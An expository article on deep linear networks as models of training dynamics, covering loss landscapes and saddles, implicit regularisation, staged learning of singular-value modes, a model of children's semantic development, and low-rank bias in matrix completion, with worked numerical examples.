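# Deep linear networks as a test case for theories of feature learning and implicit regularisation

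## What a deep linear network is and why it is studied

A deep linear network is a neural network without its nonlinear units. An ordinary neural network passes its input x, a list of numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative entries with zero. Without that second step, a network with L layers computes

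f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x,

where W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices. Researchers have used this model since the late 1980s to work out what depth does to the training of a network, apart from anything the nonlinear units do.

Adding layers to a linear network does not let it represent any new functions. The product of its weight matrices is itself a matrix, which Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, call the end-to-end matrix, and a model with that matrix as its only layer gives the same output for every input. The extra layers do not rule out any functions either, provided every hidden layer (a layer between input and output) has at least as many units as the smaller of the input and the output. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, listed this reduction to a single layer among the usual reasons for finding linear units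 uninteresting. They studied linear networks anyway because simulations had persuaded several people that gradient methods rarely get stuck when training nonlinear networks, but no analytical result supported this belief.

The extra layers change the number of weights, and training acts on the weights. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, simulate a network with 11 inputs, four hidden layers of 6 units and 4 outputs. It has 198 weights, while its end-to-end matrix has 44 entries. Infinitely many settings of the weights give the same end-to-end matrix, because multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. Adjusting the 198 weights step by step may follow a different path through the space of functions than adjusting the 44 entries directly.

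### Two weights in place of one

Training a network means reducing a loss, a number that measures the network's error on a set of examples. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient flow is the limit of this procedure as the step size goes to zero, where the weights follow a smooth curve described by a differential equation.

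The smallest deep linear network has one input, one hidden unit and one output: f(x) = w₂w₁x. Take a single example, x = 1 with target 1. The loss is

L = ½(1 − w₁w₂)².

A one-layer model on the same example has the loss ½(1 − w)², a parabola with one minimum at w = 1. With two weights, the loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, a hyperbola with one branch through (1, 1) and another through (−1, −1). The loss is ½ at the origin, which is halfway between those two points. A convex function is never higher at a midpoint than at both ends, so this loss is not convex, although the model is still linear in x.

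The gradient is zero at the origin because the gradient for each weight contains the other weight as a factor. Moving from there to (0.1, 0.1) lowers the loss from 0.500 to 0.490, while moving to (0.1, −0.1) raises it to 0.510. The origin is therefore a saddle rather than a minimum, meaning that its gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

Under gradient flow the weights obey

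dw₁/dt = w₂(1 − w₁w₂),  dw₂/dt = w₁(1 − w₁w₂).

Multiplying the left equation by w₁ and the right one by w₂ makes their right-hand sides equal, so w₁² − w₂² stays constant during training. The starting weights therefore determine where on the hyperbola training ends. Weights that start at (0.1, 0.1) go to (1, 1). Those that start at (2, 0), where the conserved difference is 4, go to about (2.06, 0.49). Weights that start at (0.1, −0.1) converge to the saddle, though even a tiny perturbation off the line w₁ = −w₂ would let them escape.

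The same equations give the speed at which the function itself changes. Write u for the product w₁w₂. Then

du/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(1 − u),

whereas the one-layer model obeys dw/dt = 1 − w. The second layer contributes the factor in front. At (0.1, 0.1) it equals 0.02, so the network moves fifty times more slowly than a one-layer model with the same output; near (1, 1) it equals 2. The initialisation scale, meaning the overall size of the weights at the start, therefore alters the course of training as well as its starting point. A small scale gives a long plateau and then a rapid rise, and in a network with many components this is the origin of staged learning.

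### The landscape with many weights

Describing larger networks requires two notions from linear algebra, singular values and rank. Every matrix maps some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, stretching or shrinking each one. The stretch factors are the singular values, and the number of nonzero singular values is the rank. The 2×2 matrix filled with ones doubles the vector (1, 1) and sends (1, −1) to zero, so its singular values are 2 and 0 and its rank is 1. A matrix with singular values 2 and 0.01 has rank 2 but behaves almost like a matrix of rank 1. Effective rank is a continuous measure that reflects this. If a hidden layer has p units, the end-to-end matrix has rank at most p.

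Baldi and Hornik described the loss surface of a linear network with one hidden layer and squared error. Assuming an invertible input covariance and distinct eigenvalues in a matrix computed from the data, they proved that the loss has one minimum, apart from equivalent solutions obtained by multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse. They also proved that every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle. At the minimum, the network performs ordinary least-squares regression and keeps only the first p principal components of the fitted values, where p is the number of hidden units. They stated without proof that the main features also hold for several hidden layers.

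The proof came 27 years later in Kawaguchi's *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016), which showed that for any depth and any layer widths, every local minimum of the squared loss is a global minimum and every other critical point (a point of zero gradient) is a saddle. Kawaguchi assumed that the input covariance and the input-output correlation have full rank, that there are no more outputs than inputs, and again that certain eigenvalues are distinct. Ordinary data with enough examples meet these conditions.

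Depth makes the saddles harder to escape. With one hidden layer, the loss at any saddle curves downward in at least one direction, so second derivatives are enough to find a way out. Kawaguchi proved that with two or more hidden layers, there are "bad" saddles with no downward curvature at all. A network with three scalar weights and loss ½(1 − w₁w₂w₃)² has one at the origin. The loss near there is approximately ½ − w₁w₂w₃, so its second derivatives are all zero at the origin. A step to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) lowers the loss by about 0.001, a tenth of the reduction from a step to (0.1, 0.1) with two weights.

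The loss at the saddles can also be calculated. Wendin and Altafini assume plentiful data and hidden layers at least as wide as the output, in which case a change of coordinates reduces the data to a list of singular values. At each critical point, the end-to-end matrix reproduces some of these values exactly and sets the others to zero, and the loss is half the sum of the squares of the values set to zero. If the data have singular values 3 and 1, the loss at a critical point can only be 5 (both set to zero), 4.5 (only the 3), 0.5 (only the 1) or 0 (neither). In a separate paper, Baldi pointed out that lower saddles have fewer directions leading out of them, which could hamper simple gradient descent.

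So the theorems rule out one kind of failure but leave open how long training takes. Kawaguchi's full-rank condition requires at least as many examples as inputs. When it holds and no hidden layer is too narrow, every global minimum computes the same function. With fewer examples than inputs, many different functions fit the data perfectly. That all minima are global does not determine which of these functions training will reach, a question that matters more for modern networks.

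### The one-layer baseline

If gradient descent on a single-layer linear model starts at zero and fits the data exactly, it reaches the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is a classical result. Suppose the only training example has inputs x = (1, 2) and target 5. The weights fit this example whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so the solutions form a line. Each gradient step is a multiple of x, so weights that start at zero stay on the line through zero and (1, 2). This line meets the line of solutions only at (1, 2), which has norm √5 ≈ 2.24. All other solutions have larger norms; for example, (5, 0) has norm 5 and (0, 2.5) has norm 2.5.

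The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the same argument for the general case. Gradient descent from zero never leaves the span of the training inputs. Any solution is the sum of a part in that span, which the data determine, and a part v perpendicular to all the inputs, which changes no prediction on the training data. By Pythagoras, the norm is smallest when v is zero, as it is for the solution gradient descent reaches. The argument also holds for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one or a few examples at a time, provided that the derivative of the loss is zero only at a perfect prediction, as with squared error, and that the step size is small enough for training to converge.

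Implicit regularisation is the tendency of a training procedure to end at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, with no penalty in the loss. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) contrasts this with ridge regression, which explicitly adds a penalty on large weights. The loss in the example above has no such penalty. For gradient flow on a one-layer model, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) recovers the general rule that the weights converge to the solution nearest their initial values, so starting at (1, 0) in the example leads to (1.8, 1.6). *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) stresses that a different optimiser, or even a different setting of the same one, can also lead to a different solution.

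The least-norm solution is the baseline for judging the effects of depth. In the example, (0, 2.5) uses only one input, which may be the better answer if only one input matters, but a one-layer model trained from zero will not find it. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) gives conditions on the initial weights under which a network with one hidden layer also ends at, or close to, the least-norm solution. So any claim that depth favours another kind of solution must state its assumptions about the initial weights.

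### The argument for the model

The case for deep linear networks as a guide to deep learning rests on three premises:

1. Layering leaves the class of functions fixed, so any change in the outcome comes from the layering.
2. Researchers can solve the equations of training.
3. The mechanism they find persists when the nonlinear units return.

The main advantage of a deep linear network is that adding layers changes how it trains but not which functions it can represent, provided the hidden layers are wide enough. In an ordinary network, an extra layer changes both, and experiments cannot easily separate the two effects. Comparing linear networks of different depths is fair only if the data, loss and optimiser stay the same.

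Training can be solved exactly for gradient flow with convenient data and carefully chosen initial weights, but not in general. Cohen and Razin, for instance, assume balanced layers, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ for each adjacent pair. This is the matrix counterpart of starting the scalar network with w₁² = w₂², and gradient flow preserves it. They argue that near-zero initial weights are almost balanced, and that the fixed discrepancy shrinks relative to the weights as they grow. This is reasonable for small initial weights but does not justify the assumption for large ones.

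Extending results from linear to nonlinear networks can require unrealistic assumptions. Kawaguchi extended his landscape theorem to ReLU networks by assuming that each path through the network is switched on or off at random, independently of the input and the weights. Averaged over that randomness, the ReLU network becomes linear, so the theorem applies. But a real ReLU unit is on exactly when its weighted input is positive, so its state depends on both the input and the weights.

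Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First*, defend the premise on other grounds. The scalar network learned slowly near the origin because each layer's size scales the other's rate of change, and they argue that this feedback operates in any layered network, with or without nonlinear units. They attribute four phenomena to it: emergence (a sudden gain in some ability as a model gets more data or parameters), neural collapse (the last hidden layer's representations of each class contracting to a single point), the difference between lazy training (the internal representation barely changes) and rich training (it changes substantially), and grokking (good performance on new data arriving long after the network has fitted its training data). They want researchers to prioritise layered structure over nonlinear units "until its limits are fully explored".

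Their example for emergence shows both the appeal and the difficulty of using linear models to explain nonlinear networks. The task consists of many parity problems, each of which requires deciding whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of ones. A linear model with two weights per skill, calibrated only on the first skill, predicted when a two-layer ReLU network would acquire the others. However, the linear model received each parity function as an input, while the ReLU network had to construct them. The linear model therefore predicts when the network acquires each skill, but not how it constructs the features. Nam and colleagues concede that explaining some phenomena may require nonlinear units.

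In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare deep linear networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists solve exactly to learn what to look for in systems they cannot solve. They list several behaviours that the linear model retains, including loss surfaces dominated by saddles, abrupt transitions during training, and biases that depend on the initial weights. They contrast it with the opposite simplification, a network that is nonlinear in its input but linear in its weights. That model is also solvable, but its internal representation does not change during training, so it has no feature learning. Of solvable models that are nonlinear in both input and weights, they write that "each captures a slice of fully nonlinear learning dynamics", with no unified framework yet. This limitation surely applies at least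 as strongly to deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units.

Researchers disagree about how much a resemblance between deep linear and nonlinear networks proves. If a deep linear network shows plateaus or low rank, then layering is enough to produce them, and any explanation that requires nonlinear units is wrong. But these effects could have a different cause in a ReLU network or a transformer. Stronger evidence would come from changing, in the nonlinear network, the quantity that the linear theory identifies as important, such as the initialisation scale, and finding that the effect changes by the predicted amount.

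## Why the components of a task are learned one after another

Most tasks have several components. For example, a network that predicts the properties of living things has to learn what separates animals from plants and what separates birds from fish. A deep linear network that starts from small weights learns such components one after another, strongest first, with a plateau in the loss before each one. This happens because of the same feedback that slowed the scalar network near the origin. A one-layer model trained on the same data makes progress on all the components from the start. For networks with one hidden layer, an exact formula describes the whole course of training.

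### A quantity that training conserves

Two matrices summarise the data. The input-output correlation matrix, Σ_yx, is the average over the examples of target times input, and the input correlation matrix, Σ_x, is the average of input times input. For a network with two weight matrices and half the average squared error as its loss, gradient flow is

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀE,  dW₂/dt = EW₁ᵀ,  with E = Σ_yx − W₂W₁Σ_x.

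Multiply the equation for W₂ on the left by W₂ᵀ, and the equation for W₁ on the right by W₁ᵀ. Both right-hand sides become W₂ᵀEW₁ᵀ, so

W₂ᵀ(dW₂/dt) = (dW₁/dt)W₁ᵀ.

Adding this equation to its transpose gives the derivative of W₂ᵀW₂ on the left and the derivative of W₁W₁ᵀ on the right, so the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ stays constant throughout training. With one weight per layer, this reduces to the conserved difference of squares from the scalar network. Cohen and Razin prove the same law for every adjacent pair of layers at any depth, and for losses other than squared error.

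When the constant is zero, the layers are balanced. The output directions of each layer are then the input directions of the next, and all the layers have the same nonzero singular values. If the end-to-end matrix of L balanced layers has a singular value u, the corresponding singular value of each layer is u^(1/L).

When the layers are not balanced, the weaker one changes more. In the scalar network that started at (2, 0), the strong weight moved by 0.06 and the weak one by 0.49. Saxe's *Précis of Deep linear neural networks*, a summary of a doctoral thesis, uses this effect to model how practice improves people's ability to judge the orientation of a visual pattern. In the model, a lower layer already responds to orientation and a decision layer starts at zero. The decision layer changes earlier and more, which agrees with experiments that found larger changes in higher visual areas of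 the brain than in lower ones.

### The solution for two layers

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations for a network with one hidden layer under three conditions. The inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and with unit variance), so Σ_x is the identity matrix. The initial weights are small and balanced, and they are aligned with the data.

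The singular values of the input-output correlation matrix divide the task into modes. Each mode consists of a singular value s, an input direction and an output direction, and s measures how strongly the two directions go together in the data. In an aligned network, each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer, which connects its input direction to its output direction and to nothing else. The modes then do not interact. Each behaves like the earlier scalar network, with s as its target instead of 1. If its two weights start equal and have product u, the sum of their squares is 2u, so

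du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth starts slowly, as before, and slows again at the end because the error is small. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀),

where u₀ is the starting value. It reaches half its final height at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). Almost all of the dependence on s comes from the denominator, so a mode three times as strong takes roughly a third of the time.

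In a task with two modes, s = 3 and s = 1, that both start at u₀ = 0.001, the strong mode reaches half its target at t = ln(2999)/6 ≈ 1.33 and the weak one at t = ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45. When the strong mode is halfway to its target, the weak one has reached only 1.4 per cent of its own. In a one-layer model, each mode obeys dw/dt = s − w, so a mode that starts at zero follows w = s(1 − e^(−t)) and reaches half its target at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whatever its strength.

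| Time | Two layers, s = 3 | Two layers, s = 1 | One layer, s = 3 | One layer, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 1.90 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 2.59 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 2.85 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 2.95 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 2.98 | 0.99 |

The loss of the two-layer network starts at 5, falls to about 0.45 by t = 2, stays near there while the weak mode is small, and then drops to zero. The loss of the one-layer model has no such plateau.

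### Deeper networks

With L balanced and aligned layers, each layer contributes a = u^(1/L) to a mode. The gradient for one layer contains the product of all the others, so da/dt = a^(L−1)(s − u). Since u = a^L, the chain rule gives

du/dt = L·u^(2−2/L)·(s − u).

Setting L = 1 gives the one-layer model, and L = 2 gives the equation above. Cohen and Razin derive a general equation for balanced layers, in which the end-to-end matrix moves faster along directions where it already has large singular values. The factor L·u^(2−2/L) is the speed-up along a mode with singular value u, and it does not depend on alignment. Cohen and Razin compare the effect to momentum, because a network that starts near zero moves most easily in the directions it has already taken.

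Depth changes how long the network takes to leave the starting plateau. While u is much smaller than s, the error is roughly s, and the equation reduces to du/dt ≈ L·s·u^(2−2/L). For two layers, integrating this gives a wait of about ln(s/u₀)/(2s). For three or more layers the logarithm becomes a power:

wait ≈ u₀^(−(1−2/L)) / ((L − 2)s).

With three layers and u₀ = 0.001 this is 10/s, or about 3.3 for the mode with s = 3 and 10 for the mode with s = 1. Solving the full equation gives halfway points of 3.14 and 9.14, so the approximation is good. The starting scale matters much more than it does with two layers. Cutting u₀ by a factor of a thousand multiplies the three-layer waits by ten, but only roughly doubles the two-layer times, to 2.49 and 6.91.

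How much depth slows training depends on what stays fixed as layers are added. If each layer's weight starts at 0.1, the wait for the mode with s = 1 is about 10 with three layers, 50 with four and 333 with five, because each added layer makes the initial product of the weights smaller. If the product itself starts at 0.001, the waits are about 10, 16 and 21. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli held the initial product fixed, accounted for the smaller steps that deeper networks need, and found that the number of steps approaches a finite limit as depth grows.

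Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli tested how learning time changes with depth by training linear networks with 2 to 99 weight matrices on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They used the best of twenty learning rates at each depth. When the starting weights were aligned, learning time levelled off as depth increased, as predicted. With ordinary random weights, it kept growing. A product of many random matrices amplifies a few directions and shrinks the rest, so most modes start close to zero. Random orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1, avoid this, and with them learning time no longer grew with depth.

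### What happens without the assumptions

Real training takes steps of finite size. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent on a two-layer network still learns the modes in sequence as the starting weights shrink to zero, provided that the step size is small enough. The proof requires a step below 1/(2s₁), where s₁ is the largest singular value, and below limits that depend on the gaps between neighbouring singular values. For modes of strength 3 and 1, any step below 1/6 is small enough. For modes of strength 3 and 2.9, the proof requires a step below about 0.006. These conditions are sufficient, and larger steps may also work.

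Gidel and colleagues also made precise the idea that small starting weights separate the modes. The wait before each mode is learned grows without limit as the starting weights shrink, so they measured time in units that grow at the same rate. In the limit, the S-curves become steps on this scale, and a mode of strength s switches on at time 1/s. In the example with s = 3 and s = 1, the weak mode takes 2.6 times as long as the strong one when u₀ = 0.001 and 2.8 times as long when u₀ = 0.000001. The ratio approaches 3 as u₀ shrinks further.

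The assumption of whitened inputs is the least realistic, since neighbouring pixels in an image, for example, are strongly correlated. Gidel and colleagues replaced it with a weaker one, that the input correlation matrix and the input-output correlation matrix share the same input directions. If the inputs have variance λ along a mode's direction, the mode follows du/dt = 2u(s − λu). It ends at s/λ, but its early growth depends only on s. A mode with s = 3 and λ = 30 ends at 0.1, yet the network learns it before a mode with s = 1 and λ = 1, which ends at 1. The network therefore learns modes in order of their input-output correlation, which can differ from the order of their final size.

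Measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the departure from this weaker assumption was about 0.03 for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 0.17 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. The departure from whitening was about 0.7 for all three. By these figures, the improvement is a factor of about 25 for the smaller datasets and 4 for ImageNet, although the paper describes it as two orders of magnitude. The guarantee is also weak over long training, because the bound on the error caused by imperfectly shared directions grows faster than exponentially with time.

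Small random weights start out unaligned but quickly become aligned. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) explained why for a two-layer network with one output and whitened inputs. While the output is close to zero, the error is almost constant, so the equations for the weights are linear. The part of the weights that links the relevant input direction to the output grows as e^(st), and the other parts do not grow. The growing part dominates after a time of about 1/s, however small the starting weights were. The loss only starts to fall at about (1/s)·ln(s/σ²), where σ is the typical size of the starting weights. They call this silent alignment because the hidden layer aligns before the loss falls.

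With several modes, the slowest alignment has to finish well before the fastest mode takes off. In the example with s = 3 and s = 1, the estimated times are 1 for the slowest alignment and (1/3)·ln(3000) ≈ 2.7 for the fastest takeoff. This gap is modest, so the aligned solution should be a reasonable approximation, and a better one for smaller starting weights. With three or more layers, smaller starting weights slow alignment and learning at the same rate, so the theory no longer guarantees a gap between them, though alignment still came first in simulations.

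Correlated inputs cause a larger departure from this picture. The first layer aligns early with a direction distorted by the input correlations, then turns towards the right one while the loss is falling. In a ReLU network that Atanasov and colleagues trained on unwhitened CIFAR-10 images, the loss fell over many time scales instead of in a single S-curve.

The remaining assumption, that the weights start small, is essential, because depth alone does not produce staged learning. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues, 2022) extends an older solution by Fukumizu to two-layer networks whose starting weights can be large and unaligned, such as weights learned on an earlier task. The solution still assumes whitened inputs, balanced layers and a hidden layer wide enough not to restrict the rank. With large balanced weights the plateaus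 vanish, and the loss falls quickly along an exponential curve. In the scalar equation, a mode with s = 1 that starts at u₀ = 10 instead of 0.001 comes within 10 per cent of its target by t ≈ 1.15 instead of t ≈ 4.55, with no initial wait. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) extends the exact solutions to layers of unequal scale.

### From saddle to saddle

The loss plateaus in the example occur near saddle points. For singular values 3 and 1, the loss has four critical values: 5, 4.5, 0.5 and 0. Training from small weights passes near the saddles at 5 and 0.5 on its way to 0, but not the one at 4.5, where the network would have learned only the weak mode. This pattern, in which training lingers near one saddle after another and the rank of the end-to-end matrix rises at each step, is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

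Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, studied sequential learning without assuming whitened inputs or aligned, balanced weights. They scaled random Gaussian weights by a factor α and analysed the path of gradient flow as α goes to zero. Their theorem covers the departure from the origin. If the largest singular value of the gradient at zero is unique, the network leaves the origin along the path of a much smaller network with one unit in each hidden layer. It then approaches a point where every weight matrix has rank one. With squared error, the gradient at zero is proportional to the input-output correlation matrix, so the network again learns the strongest mode first. The result holds with probability 1 for two or three layers, but only with probability at least one half for deeper networks. The escape time grows as −ln α for two layers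 and as α^(−(L−2)) for L > 2 layers, consistent with the rate equation.

The rest of the sequence is a conjecture by Jacot and colleagues, who expect the network to leave the rank-one saddle as if it had two units per hidden layer, then three, and so on until it fits the data. The argument has two gaps. The random start ensures that the path leaves the origin in a suitable direction, but nothing comparable ensures that it reaches the next saddle from a suitable direction. And with more than two layers, the loss has a more complicated shape around the later saddles than around the origin. Their experiments support the conjecture. A four-layer network trained to fill in the missing entries of a rank-3 10×10 matrix showed three plateaus. The next section discusses how this bias towards low rank also affects which solution training reaches when many fit the data.

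Wider networks need smaller starting weights to learn the components of a task one after another. Jacot and colleagues set the variance of each weight to w^(−γ), where w is the number of units per hidden layer. When γ is above 1, training starts close to a saddle and far from any minimum, and the plateaus lengthen as the network gets wider. When γ is below 1, training starts close to a minimum and the plateaus disappear in wide networks. At the boundary, γ = 1, a typical starting weight is about 0.1 with 100 units per hidden layer and 0.01 with 10,000.

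It is harder to determine whether nonlinear networks follow the same sequence. According to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), all earlier theory of such sequences in deep nonlinear networks relied on an equivalence to linear networks.

### A model of children's semantic development

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals against plants, before finer ones. Their progress can stall for long periods and then speed up suddenly, and they sometimes believe things nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) argued in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that all of this follows from learning modes in stages. Their network receives an item as input and predicts its properties.

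Their simplest example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. If each item has its own input unit, the inputs are whitened. (Summing over the four items instead of averaging only changes the unit of time.) The input-output correlation matrix has four modes. The strongest, with s = √7 ≈ 2.65, represents what the items have in common. The mode that separates animals from plants has s = √3 ≈ 1.73, and the two that separate canary from salmon and oak from rose have s = 1. Starting from u₀ = 0.001, these modes reach half their final strength at t ≈ 1.49, 2.15 and 3.45. The network learns the broad distinction before the fine ones because more properties depend on it.

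The false beliefs arise because the network learns the modes at different times. Its prediction that a salmon can fly is a sum of contributions from these modes. The mode shared by all items eventually adds 1/4, because one item in four can fly, and the animal-plant mode adds another 1/4, because flying is more common among animals. The mode that separates canary from salmon subtracts 1/2, which brings the total back to zero, but the network learns it last. The prediction therefore rises to about 0.38 at t ≈ 2.6 before it falls. In a one-layer model, all the contributions grow in proportion and cancel at every moment, and Saxe and colleagues proved that such models never develop these false beliefs.

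Saxe and colleagues generated data by letting properties pass down a family tree with occasional mutations. The broader branches always had larger singular values, so the network learned broad distinctions before finer ones. Its hidden layer also developed similarly to that of an earlier nonlinear network trained on animals and plants. However, the model matches children's learning only qualitatively, and it does not directly explain the well-known finding that people often learn and use names at a middle level, such as "bird", more readily than broader or narrower ones. When trained on a family tree, the model always favours the broadest categories. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the middle-level advantage by making categories at that level very different from one another, so the result depends on how the data represent the world.

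A later study, *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024), added bias terms, the adjustable constants that most practical networks include. It showed that a linear network with a bias in its input layer first learns the average answer and gives it for every input. A bias acts like an extra input that is always 1, so it strengthens the mode that all items share. In the four-item example, the singular value of that mode rises from 2.65 to 5.92, and the mode reaches half its final strength at t ≈ 0.60 instead of 1.49. The proof requires data with a certain symmetry, which this kind of hierarchy has. But Rubruck and colleagues also saw the effect in convolutional networks (nonlinear networks designed for images) trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in linear networks without a bias whose inputs had something in common. People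 who trained on a similar task for three days also showed signs of relying on average answers early on. The evidence was the pattern in how often they correctly rejected properties that an item lacked. This pattern matches the model's early phase but does not show that people learn by the same mechanism.

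## How depth favours low-rank solutions

In the examples so far, the data determined every entry of the end-to-end matrix, so depth changed only the order in which training learned the modes. When the data do not determine every entry, that order can change the final matrix. A network that learns strong modes first may fit all the data while the weak ones are still close to zero, and training then ends at a matrix of low rank.

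### Matrices with missing entries

Most of the evidence comes from matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix from a few of its entries. Film ratings are the usual example, with a row for each user, a column for each film and most entries missing. For a linear network, this is a prediction problem in which each input selects a column and each output predicts that column's entry in one row. The loss is half the sum of squared errors on the observed entries, and the missing entries serve as the test set. Matrix sensing is a more general task in which each measurement is a weighted sum of all the entries, with known weights.

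Recovering the missing entries requires an assumption about the matrix, usually that it has low rank. A d×d matrix of rank r has r(2d − r) degrees of freedom. For a 20×20 matrix of rank 2, the survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) calculates 76 degrees of freedom, against 400 entries. A 100×100 matrix of rank 5 has 975, against 10,000 entries. Finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits the observations is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works. *Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) explains that the popular substitute is to minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. This problem is convex, and under suitable conditions its solution is the true matrix with high probability.

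A one-layer model trained from zero learns nothing about the missing entries. The loss does not depend on them, so their gradient is zero and they never move. With two layers, let E be the matrix of errors on the observed entries, with zeros elsewhere. The end-to-end matrix W = W₂W₁ then obeys

dW/dt = W₂W₂ᵀE + EW₁ᵀW₁.

The products mix the rows and columns of E, so missing entries change as well. According to *Depth Without the Magic* (2021), these changes make a bias towards low rank possible.

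### The nuclear-norm conjecture

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) studied which matrix a two-layer network finds when many fit the data. They wrote the matrix as W = UUᵀ with a square U, which makes W symmetric with no negative eigenvalues but doesn't restrict its rank. The general two-layer case reduces to this one. In one simulation they took 300 random measurements of a 50×50 matrix of rank 2, fewer than the 1,275 free entries in a symmetric matrix of that size. Gradient descent with small steps, started near zero, still recovered the matrix well, and the solution's nuclear norm was close to the smallest possible for a matrix that fits the measurements.

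They conjectured that this holds in general when gradient flow starts from αX₀, where X₀ is any full-rank matrix. If the matrices at the end of training approach a limit that fits the data as α shrinks to zero, then according to the conjecture that limit has the smallest nuclear norm of all the matrices that fit.

An example with one measurement shows why it is plausible that depth favours low-rank solutions. Suppose a two-layer network represents a diagonal matrix with entries a and b, and the only observation is 2a + b = 2. Both entries start at α. Gradient flow multiplies a by e^(4s) and b by e^(2s), where s is the accumulated error, so b = √(αa) throughout. With α = 10⁻⁶, training ends near a = 1 and b = 0.001, which is close to the solution with the least nuclear norm, (1, 0), whose norm is 1. A one-layer model trained from zero ends at (0.8, 0.4), whose norm is 1.2. In the two-layer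 network, the entry with more influence on the measurement grows faster, and a smaller α gives it more time to outgrow the other.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for initialisations proportional to the identity matrix when the measurement matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. Such matrices share their eigenvectors, so the problem separates into growth rates like those above. The proof does not apply when the matrices do not commute, as in most completion problems.

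For the other cases, Gunasekar and colleagues relied on experiments. They searched a grid of up to 150,000 completion problems on 3×3 matrices, discarding those with no valid completion. Starting weights of size 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵ gave nearly minimal nuclear norms, but weights of size 1 often did not. They also used 100,000 real ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. Gradient descent on two factors reached a nuclear norm of 8,876, compared with a minimum of 8,391. Its test error was 0.263, lower than the minimum-norm solution's 0.288. A one-layer model had a norm of 20,912 and a test error of 1.000. In some simulations, the norm from gradient descent was above the minimum by an amount they could not fully explain, and they acknowledged that this might weaken the conjecture.

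### How singular values grow at any depth

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended the question to deeper networks. They began from the equation for the end-to-end matrix of balanced layers. With G for the negative gradient of the loss with respect to W (in matrix completion, G is the error matrix E), it reads

dW/dt = Σⱼ (WWᵀ)^((j−1)/L) G (WᵀW)^((L−j)/L),

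where j runs from 1 to L. Let σ be a singular value of W, with unit output direction u and unit input direction v. Multiply the equation by uᵀ on the left and v on the right. Each power of WWᵀ or WᵀW turns into the same power of σ², so every one of the L terms becomes σ^(2−2/L)·uᵀGv. On the left only dσ/dt remains, because a unit vector can turn but not lengthen. Hence

dσ/dt = L·σ^(2−2/L)·uᵀGv.

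The last factor measures how strongly the data drive learning along this direction. The equation extends the rate equation for aligned modes to incomplete data, a wide class of losses, and singular directions that rotate during training.

Depth changes the power of σ in the growth rate. Suppose the data pull equally on two directions with singular values 1 and 0.01. With one layer, both grow at the same speed. The larger one grows 100 times faster with two layers, about 460 times faster with three and 1,000 times faster with four. In deeper networks, small singular values therefore stay small while large ones account for most of the fit. In the single-measurement example, b ends at 0.4 with one layer, 0.001 with two and about 0.000008 with three.

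The equation alone does not determine the final rank, because the gradient along each direction also changes during training. Arora and colleagues therefore ran experiments on random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. They varied the number of observed entries in steps of 250 and trained networks with two, three and four layers, none with a hidden layer narrow enough to limit the rank. Networks with three or four layers recovered the matrix much more accurately than two-layer networks when few entries were observed, but every depth succeeded when many were.

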